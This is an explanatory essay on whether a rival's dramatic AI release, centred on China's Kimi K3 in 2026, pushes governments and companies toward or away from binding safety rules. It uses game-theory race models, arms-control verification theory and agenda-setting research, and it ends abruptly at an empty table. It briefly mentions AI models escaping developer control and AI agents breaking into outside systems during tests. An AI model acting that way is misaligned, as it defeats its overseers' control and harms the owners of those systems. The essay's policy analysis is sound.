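# How a rival's dramatic AI capability demonstration affects the adoption of binding safety commitments

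## What counts as a capability demonstration and a binding commitment

When a rival country or company shows a striking new artificial intelligence (AI) capability, governments and AI companies may accept binding safety rules sooner because the technology looks more serious. They may also refuse such rules because a developer bound by them could fall behind. Governments faced the same problem during the Cold War, after nuclear tests and the launch of the first satellites.

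On 17 July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot released an AI model called Kimi K3. AP's *Chinese AI Model Takes U.S. by Surprise* (2026) reports that K3 led one ranking of coding ability and appeared to be catching up with the best models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had already introduced a safety bill in Congress in June. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists it among the bills that would require developers of the most advanced models to adopt a risk management framework.

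Both sides of the debate over regulation then used K3 to argue their case. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, said it showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation (Constantin 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory safety testing of every model before release (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, also asked for mandatory testing of cutting-edge models. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* cites a Bloomberg columnist who thought China's advances could be a "gift" to American AI firms because they strengthened the case against regulation.

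K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and run it on their own machines. Amodei worries that the makers of such models can hardly apply safeguards or monitor use once copies are in circulation. It was less clear whether K3 was also a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time. A week after the release, Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* described the early technical verdict as lukewarm and put K3 well behind the leading models at finding security flaws in software.

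### Demonstrations of power and demonstrations of danger

A capability demonstration is a public event, such as a release, a test or an announcement, that makes others raise their estimate of what an actor's technology can do. Because the definition depends on others' estimates, K3 counts even if its reputation exceeded its performance. One analyst quoted by AP believed it did, and compared the response to the overreaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek's model in early 2025. A secret laboratory breakthrough does not count until outsiders learn of it. The demonstration need not be intentional, so an accident counts if it reveals an ability that nobody outside had suspected.

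Scholars of military power use a narrower idea, the deliberate display. Montgomery (2019), in *Signals of strength*, argues that states often stage demonstrations because military strength is hard to gauge from outside, and deterring an enemy or reassuring an ally can depend on their believing in it. *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in *International Security*, describes a trade-off between revealing a secret capability for political advantage and hiding it so that it stays effective in war. AI companies have more reason to reveal their capabilities because they need customers, but they too can demonstrate a capability while withholding the product from most customers. For example, Anthropic alerted the federal government to what its model Mythos could do but gave access only to a handful of cybersecurity companies, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development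 deemed too dangerous*.

How others interpret a demonstration matters more for safety rules than how large it is. It is a demonstration of power if they see it mainly as evidence that the rival has gained an advantage, and a demonstration of danger if they see it mainly as evidence that the technology can harm everyone, including its owner. The same event can be interpreted both ways. Sacks treated K3 as a sign that America could lose a race. The Semafor columnist who doubted K3's performance still considered it a hazard, because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and hackers could then use it. One person can also hold both views. Asked about AI after the Mythos announcement, Senator Ted Cruz spoke of enormous productivity gains and "very real downside risks" in the same sentence.

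This makes it hard to predict a response from the event alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, notes that people interpret the evidence for AI risks differently, and asks which "warning shots" (limited accidents that reveal a larger threat) would matter to which decision-makers. An interpretation also doesn't determine which policy someone will support. Someone who sees K3 as a Chinese advance might still want mandatory testing, provided it applies to Chinese models as well. Fear of the technology may not slow a race, either. The formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) implies that a warning shot leaves a race largely unchanged unless it changes the players' payoffs, for instance by prompting regulators to impose liability, and that it speeds the race up under some beliefs.

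### Rivals among states and among companies

A "rival" can be a state or a company, and K3 involved both, since it was a Chinese advance for the American government and a cheaper competitor that threatened revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI joined dozens of technology firms in a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models, which Anthropic declined to sign. Sacks and others accused Anthropic of lobbying to hobble Chinese competitors that endangered its business, which Amodei denied. Whatever Anthropic's motive, a company can gain from a safety rule that burdens its rivals more, so its support for a rule after a demonstration is ambiguous evidence that it cares about safety. Rivals can also be companies in the same country, so a new OpenAI model can put pressure on Anthropic's safety policies without any contest between states.

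Governments can see the same release differently, as a domestic success or a rival's advance. Kimi K3 appeared shortly before Xi Jinping opened China's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and AP judged that the timing was probably no coincidence. Xi told the conference that AI should be a "symphony of global cooperation" and not one country's solo. Three days later, the state newspaper China Daily published an editorial, *Kimi K3 moment should prompt some to rethink AI's future* (2026), whose headline treated the release as a lesson for others. Thorbecke recalls in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI* that Washington first reacted with panic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table" and accused Chinese firms of distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Beijing rejected the charge.

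Bessent's threat is one of several kinds of measures that are easy to confuse with safety commitments. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, models or other technology abroad. They are binding and carry real penalties, but they usually restrain the rival's development and leave the country that imposes them free to build. In November 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department moved against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Tighter export controls after a demonstration are therefore evidence of a competitive response, and only sometimes of a safety one. An exception came in 2026, when the US government briefly placed export controls on Anthropic and the company temporarily disabled two of its own models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

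### From talks to treaties

Outcomes form a rough ladder, on which each rung is harder to step down from than the one below.

Talks are the weakest form of commitment. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. On 10 November Bessent outlined exchanges on testing advanced models before release and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

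The next kind of commitment is the political pledge, in which leaders state what they will or will not do. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays his account along with the Chinese state agency's version, in which Xi spoke more loosely of ensuring that AI "remains under human control". Neither version includes a penalty for breaking the pledge.

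A voluntary commitment is a public pledge that a company can drop without legal consequence. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

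Domestic law comes above that, as do government orders that carry penalties. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which provides for fines. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) gives 2 August 2025 as the date when the Act's duties began to apply to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

The strongest binding commitment is a treaty with verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. No such treaty exists for AI. In nuclear arms control, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, provided for on-site inspections. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was binding but had no such provisions, which makes it a slightly weaker commitment. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, explains that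 a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint of almost any kind requires states to check on one another. In practice, that would mean monitoring how developers use the specialised chips on which they train large models.

A binding commitment is a duty backed by domestic law, a treaty or an enforceable contract, with a consequence for breach. That consequence distinguishes it from a pledge with similar content. Outside audits illustrate the difference. Both the September accord and a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress include them. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could ask a federal judge to halt the model.

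A binding rule is not necessarily strict. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge could act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Official prohibitions are often not binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 24 prohibitions aimed at what a model can do, as opposed to how people use it, and only a fifth of them were binding. Capability bans are the most relevant here because a regulator can test for a capability before release but can punish misuse only after it happens.

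Moving down the ladder counts as an effect, just as moving up does. The clearest case is repeal. Soon after returning to office, Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI oversight, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Delay is a less obvious case. Colorado's legislature postponed the start of the state's AI law from February to 30 June 2026, although MeriTalk attributes the vote to worries about compliance costs and mentions no foreign rival. Another level of government can also weaken a commitment. In 2025, supporters of a federal pause on state AI regulation argued that state-by-state rules were holding the country back in its race with China, according to endorsements collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Anthropic's draft would move in both directions by creating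 federal duties and overriding some state laws.

### Four questions for every case

To judge whether a demonstration moved anyone up or down this ladder, it helps to ask whether the measure was already in progress, whether the decision-makers cited the demonstration, what changed in the text, and how long the change took.

Obernolte introduced his bill a month before K3, and Anthropic had also published the framework behind its own draft in June, so K3 cannot have caused either. It could still have changed their pace or wording, so any history of a measure has to start before the demonstration.

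Public references to a demonstration are useful evidence of its influence, but weak on their own. Although Sacks named K3, he is an adviser and neither votes on bills nor signs them. K3 gave Amodei an occasion to warn about open-weight models, but he had long held that view. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That reason concerns the rivalry in general, and crediting it to one release would be a stretch.

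Comparing drafts takes more work but is more informative. By November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan was reworking another frontier-AI bill, the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents, require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and override only less stringent state laws. These changes affect what the bill requires and of whom, and a researcher looking for a demonstration's influence can try to match each one to an event.

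Both short and long gaps between events can mislead us about whether one caused the other. In the second week of September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly accused his company and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. California enacted a law on independent AI auditors on 9 September, and The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* covers both events. But a bill must pass the legislature before a governor can sign it, so the warning can hardly have caused the law. A long gap can also mislead because it leaves more time for other causes to intervene.

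Even with all four answers, cause is hard to establish. There are few cases, and they differ in technology, government and decade. Other events may also have contributed to any new American rule. Between K3's release and the end of 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems during tests, the chipmaker Nvidia faced a security scandal, and Democrats won both houses of Congress in an election in which 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The sample is also biased because people remember the demonstrations that caused an uproar. A month before K3, another Chinese company, Zhipu, released GLM-5.2, which software developers around the world said could work almost as well as the top American models at a lower price. A study that started from famous policy reactions would probably omit it, and would then overestimate how often a rival's advance changes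 the rules.

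## Game-theory models of how a rival's progress changes the incentive to accept limits

Because there are few real cases to compare, and each has several causes, theorists have turned to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Models can't establish what a government did after a rival's demonstration. Theorists can use them to separate the beliefs that a demonstration might change, such as how far ahead the rival is or how damaging defeat would be, and to work out whether each change raises or lowers the incentive to accept limits.

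### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to comply with a limit on AI development or to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute this picture to people who want their country to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. In their illustrative table, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A country therefore gains by racing whether its rival holds back (4 points instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). Both race, and both do worse than if neither had. Trust would not change this result, because even a country that was certain of its rival's restraint would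 race.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They start from the premises used to justify racing, that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If so, a rival that is about to lose has reason to attack the leader's data centres before the leader finishes. The leader may also lose control of a system that can, by assumption, overwhelm any army, because the sudden leap in capability needed for such an advantage would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if the leader keeps control, the few people who run the system could overpower their own country's institutions. A state that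 accepts this argument would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, even if it could be the only one to build it.

The argument depends on that last preference, which holds only if the dangers of winning outweigh the gains. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and they give an example in which a rational state goes ahead anyway. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. It regards both outcomes as equally ruinous, so it builds. A demonstration could change either estimate. If an AI system escaped from its developer during a test, American officials might raise their estimate of losing control to 30% and stop. If a Chinese laboratory then announced a breakthrough, they might put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 50%, and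 building would again seem worth the 30% risk.

### How much trust compliance requires

Swapping the top two payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, so that mutual compliance is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3, turns it into a trust dilemma. These numbers are illustrative, but we can use them to work out how much trust a country needs before complying makes sense.

Let p be the country's confidence, from 0 to 1, that its rival will comply. Complying brings 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Racing brings 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise. Complying is the better choice when 4p is greater than 3p + 2(1 − p), which means when p is above two-thirds. In general, let R be the payoff when both comply, T the payoff for racing against a complier, P the payoff when both race, and S the payoff for complying against a racer. Then:

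trust threshold = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

By complying, a country loses P − S if its rival races and gains R − T if its rival also complies. The table shows how different demonstrations could move the threshold.

| What officials come to believe | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Power: falling behind is far worse than they thought | 4 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 0.86 |
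| Power: leading is worth far more than they thought | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Danger: a two-sided race harms both racers | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Danger: a country that complies alone suffers as much | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.67 |
| Danger: a country that races alone suffers too | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.44 |

A rival's capability demonstration makes compliance harder whether it convinces officials that falling behind would be a disaster or that the lead is worth more than mutual restraint. In the first case, they need to be 86% sure the rival will comply before they do so themselves, up from 67%. In the second, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and they do better by breaking the limits even if they are certain the rival will comply.

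The effect of a demonstration of danger depends on who gets hurt. If racing is harmful only when both countries race, officials would comply even if they thought the rival more likely to cheat than not. But if a country that complies alone suffers equally from its rival's racing, restraint no longer protects it. P and S then fall by the same amount, and the threshold returns to 0.67. A technology that injures a bystander country would presumably also injure the country that builds it, however. In that case T falls by the same amount too, and the threshold drops to 0.44. So when a rival's accident would hurt everyone, evidence of danger favours limits only if officials conclude that their own programme could hurt them too.

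Katzke and Futerman are much more optimistic about trust. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. These put the threshold at about 0.11, so verification could be far from perfect, as they say. They add that the threshold falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, but the table shows an exception. When danger lowers P and S together, the gap between R and P grows from 2 to 3.5 and the threshold stays the same.

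Lowering the payoff from racing or raising p can get a country over its threshold. A penalty for breach lowers the payoff, as a fine does for a company. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise between states could change the payoffs enough when survival is at stake. They rely on verification, which raises p without changing the payoffs. Opponents of limits who claim that nobody could verify Chinese compliance are also making a claim about p, and it matters far more at a threshold of 0.86 than at 0.11.

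### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers as choosing how much safety to give up. A model that only lets countries choose between complying and racing leaves out how recklessly they race.

Each team gets a random capability between zero and a maximum. The team then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. A team gets 1 for winning safely, and everyone gets 0 if the winner causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which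 no team would gain by changing only its own.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The weaker team can win only by cutting its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap in capability. If the leader's safety level is s, the laggard would win with a safety level just under s minus the gap, and that is also roughly its payoff. By staying behind it gets s × (1 − enmity). Cutting corners is therefore not worthwhile as long as s is no higher than the gap divided by enmity. The leader can afford that much safety and no more:

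leader's safety = min(1, gap / enmity)

With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the laggard narrows the gap to 0.1, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1 to stay in front. It still wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 90%. With enmity at 0.5, the same narrowing raises the chance of disaster from zero to 80%.

The effect of a demonstration therefore depends on who makes it. The race becomes more dangerous if a laggard reveals that it has almost caught up, and safer if a leader reveals that it is further ahead than anyone thought, because the laggard then has less reason to gamble.

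Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements only briefly, but the payoffs in their model can also be used to work out what a binding limit would be worth. If both teams had to maintain full safety, the leader would still win and receive a payoff of 1. Without the limit, at an enmity of 1, it expects 0.5 when the gap is 0.5 and only 0.1 when the gap is 0.1. The leader therefore has most to gain from an enforceable limit when its rival is close behind. But a close race also makes the limit harder to keep, because the laggard gains more by cheating. With a gap of 0.1, it could drop its safety level to just under 0.9, win, and receive almost 0.9, whereas complying would bring it nothing. With a gap of 0.5, cheating would bring it only about 0.5. The model thus offers no support for proposing a limit without a way to check compliance.

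### When more information raises the risk

Much of the paper compares three states of knowledge: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows all of them. Surprisingly, the first is always the safest. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners would help, and every team picks the same safety level.

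Whether disaster is more likely when teams know only their own capability or when all capabilities are public depends on enmity and on how much capability matters. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that range from 0 to 2. Putting these values into the formulas gives a chance of disaster of zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a reckless winner appears only when both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take risks if their capabilities are close. But if enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, public knowledge is safer, with a 67% chance of disaster against 78% when each team knows only its own capability.

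A capability demonstration moves a race from private towards public knowledge, so it matters here whether that shift is beneficial. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a more favourable answer by adding luck and dropping the assumption that the highest score always wins. How much luck matters depends on the "decisiveness" of the race, which is how strongly a performance lead raises the chance of winning. In their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6 and over 99% if it is 50. At infinite decisiveness luck vanishes, and they recover the result that the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity.

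Public knowledge then makes rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close. In a highly decisive race between bitter rivals, the second effect is larger, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. Public knowledge is safer when the race is less decisive, because a small lead no longer guarantees victory and both sides have room to take precautions. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is the more dangerous of the two above a decisiveness of about 6. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end.

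A demonstration shows how far a rival has got, and it can also persuade others that the goal is within reach and that extra effort will be worthwhile. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain, and American spending on the bomb then rose steeply. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the risk in the same way if it has little basis.

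Four historical cases illustrate the model, one for each combination of public or private knowledge and a large or small gap. The most instructive is the missile race of the late 1950s, because the Soviet Union claimed a capability without demonstrating it. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. A credible disclosure of the real number might have prevented the build-up, but the Soviet government had strong reasons not to make one.

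Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their four cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases can't test it, and some fit awkwardly. They classify South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a "small gap" case, though the superpowers' arsenals were vastly larger than the six weapons South Africa built. They also use Sputnik's launch, which sped up the American programme, as their example of a public demonstration between close rivals.

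In other models, a close race is not always the worst kind. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager study bargains in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have renounced nuclear weapons with civilian nuclear power. When the rewards of leading are high, such a bargain can stop a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. The laggard has to remain a credible competitor, since otherwise the leader could stop sharing without consequence. By this reasoning, a demonstration by a distant laggard could make an agreement possible by giving the leader a reason to bargain. Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe present a related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a capable laggard cuts corners when it is just behind a bitter rival,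 and the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

### Monitoring that reassures also exposes

States rarely agree to verification, which is puzzling if so much depends on it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and that rivals could in principle agree to keep the same balance of power for less money. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

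Their answer is that inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspection that confirms a base holds no banned weapons may also reveal how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it (the transparency requirement), and the information it provides must not give the monitoring side too great a military advantage (the security requirement). If any monitoring that would deter cheating would also reveal too much, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer one.

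Their model has one state that could arm secretly and another that watches it, over many periods. Consider an agreement without inspections, where the watching state has only its spies and satellites. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the other state will keep the agreement if:

(chance that arming succeeds or the watcher detects it) × (value of the agreement) ≥ (chance of success × gain from the new weapon) − cost of trying

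A demonstration of power can make this condition harder to meet by making the technology look more valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that the agreement is worth 2, an attempt to arm costs 0.1 and succeeds 10% of the time, and the new weapon would bring a gain of 5. The watcher then needs to detect a failed attempt at least 11% of the time. If a demonstration convinces everyone that the weapon is worth 10, the required detection rate rises to 39%. Spies and satellites might manage 11% but fall well short of 39%, in which case only inspections would be enough, and these are the kind of monitoring that states are most reluctant to accept.

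Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three settings that account for almost 40% of global arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, even though it had no weapons programme left to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most American–Soviet agreements covered arms that each side could monitor on its own.

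Katzke and Futerman expect general limits on AI to fail because military and civilian systems look nearly alike and AI will spread through the whole economy. Inspectors would therefore have to see almost everything, which would expose a great deal about AI developers and governments. They are more hopeful about a ban limited to superintelligence, since building it would require huge data centres that satellites can see. They concede that violations would be harder to detect if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

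Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, find a similar problem in joint safety research. Work on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon touches on national secrets, and a leading state may fear that any cooperation will help its rival catch up. They consider research on verification methods one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

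### Which capabilities rivals choose to show

Models of races treat information as something that arrives on its own, but the rival often decides what others see. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes a trade-off between political advantage and secrecy. This trade-off implies that a state will tend to show capabilities that remain useful once the enemy knows about them and hide those the enemy could then counter.

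Emery-Xu and colleagues give examples of both disclosure and secrecy. They suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs in 1952 and 1953 partly to deter each other, and a bomb still works after the enemy has seen it. The Soviet Union put its biological weapons programme in closed cities that most maps left out. Secrecy can also help during the race itself, since even a proof of concept can prompt rivals to try harder.

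The demonstrations we can study are a selected group, because their makers mostly expected to benefit from them. A government that thought a display would lead its rivals to demand inspections or start a crash programme had reason not to stage one. Accidents are an exception because nobody chooses them, but they are also more likely to show danger than power. If binding rules follow accidents more often than deliberate displays, part of the difference may be that governments avoid displays they expect to lead to such rules.

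Officials who know that a rival shows only its successes should discount what they see, but they may also suspect that it is hiding something better. The missile race shows how much that suspicion can cost when officials have no way to check it.

### What real cases could test

All of these models treat a country or company as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs, which could not describe the conflicting American reactions to Kimi K3. A demonstration could change a country's policy by strengthening one faction, even if nobody changed their mind about the technology. The models also assume that players know the payoffs. Each team in *Racing to the Precipice* knows how much its rival's victory would hurt it, but governments argue about this, and a demonstration may change their view.

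The most doubtful assumption for AI is that the race has a single prize. If winning once decides the whole contest, a small lead is worth great risks. But AI companies have so far released one model after another and kept selling them after losing the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether even the first AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. In a contest with many rounds, each side can also punish the other later for breaking an agreement, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than in a one-off race.

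Some predictions are still specific enough to check. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that a leader will spend less time testing its models after a laggard shows that it has almost caught up, but not after extending its own lead. Release dates and safety-test records could show whether this happens, if we can separate the rival's effect from that of ordinary commercial deadlines. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that governments will first limit what they can monitor from outside, and that after a demonstration of power they will demand more intrusive checks on the rival while resisting the same checks at home.

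It is hard to tell whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because a distrustful government races in both. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a government had good reason to believe its rival was complying with a limit. It would then comply too in a trust dilemma, but try to get ahead in a prisoner's dilemma. Such cases are rare in AI, so most must come from nuclear history or simulated crises.

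## How urgency and futility arguments work

When a rival demonstrates a dramatic AI capability, legislators, ministries and companies argue over what it means and how to respond. Game theorists leave out this argument when they treat a country as a single player. Political scientists were studying how such arguments turn into policy long before modern AI, mostly in cases of disasters and domestic reform.

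### From event to policy

In the late 1970s John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport policy. He concluded in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems and solutions develop separately. Specialists work on proposals for years and wait for a problem to attach them to. Their chance comes in a policy window, a short period when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. If Kingdon is right, governments that act after a rival's demonstration will mostly adopt proposals that had already been written.

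American controls on chip exports fit this pattern. In 2021 a federal commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. President Biden's administration imposed broad controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that ChatGPT then made senior officials more worried about AGI, and that their policy centred on using chips to slow China down. They already had export controls for this purpose, while a treaty with inspections would have required a design that no government had tried. The timing therefore favoured export controls, even among officials who feared the technology as much as the rival.

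In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Such events help groups that wanted change and had been losing. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long stalemate in Congress over liability for spills, and the Oil Pollution Act followed a year later. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 had a less clear effect on legislation, because supporters and opponents of nuclear power were both well organised and fought over what the accident meant.

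A rival's AI release looks more like the Three Mile Island accident than the Exxon Valdez oil spill. It usually has no victims, and organised groups on both sides can cite it as evidence, as they did with Kimi K3. Birkland's cases suggest that attention will rise sharply but the law may not change.

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde define securitisation as presenting an issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable and having an audience accept that this justifies measures outside ordinary politics. A speech alone is only an attempt at securitisation, because the audience may reject it. Heeks and He (2024) reviewed the literature in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* and concluded that securitisation largely drives the idea of an AI cold war.

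The theory's predictions depend on what the audience thinks is in danger. If the audience thinks the nation's position is at risk, officials can justify sanctions on the rival and exemptions for their own developers. If it thinks public safety is at risk, they can use the same emergency reasoning to halt a model at home.

### Little time left for what?

The urgency argument, the claim that a demonstration leaves little time, can be used for or against binding safety commitments. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used it to speed up military AI. He said "the risks of not moving fast enough" outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes him alongside other officials who invoke the race.

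At a 2023 Senate hearing on how to regulate AI, Dario Amodei warned of grave threats to national security within two to three years. But he added that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, and Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reads the testimony as encouragement to accelerate. The same short timeline can thus be used to argue for regulation, faster development, or both.

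Saying that time is running out doesn't justify a policy without a further premise about what happens at the deadline. Urgency is a reason to shorten testing if a rival is about to gain a permanent advantage, but a reason to adopt a binding rule sooner if developers are about to release something they can't control.

Kingdon would expect the outcome to depend partly on whose proposal is ready. It also depends on whom officials blame. Deborah Stone, a political scientist who studied how people explain social problems, pointed out that when people identify a problem's cause, they also imply who should fix it. If officials blame an American developer for a new danger, Congress can regulate that company, just as it could regulate the oil company behind the Exxon Valdez spill. Congress can't legislate for China, so if officials blame China, their remaining options are sanctions, export controls,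 negotiation or faster development at home.

Which part of government takes charge also matters. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones showed in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that moving an issue to a different institution can change how officials understand it. China's agencies already describe AI in different ways. The National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. In September 2026 the head of the Ministry of State Security warned that AI threatened political and ideological security, and singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If the security ministry led the response to the next American release, Beijing would be more likely to treat it as a foreign threat than as a technology to adopt.

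### Futility, jeopardy and perversity

Opponents of a rule need to answer the claim that it is urgent. The economist Albert Hirschman catalogued the ways they do so in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), after reading two centuries of attacks on civil rights, universal suffrage and the welfare state. They argue that the reform will achieve nothing (futility), sacrifice something more valuable than it gains (jeopardy), or worsen the problem it is meant to solve (perversity). Common objections to AI limits fit these types.

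| Objection | Type | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
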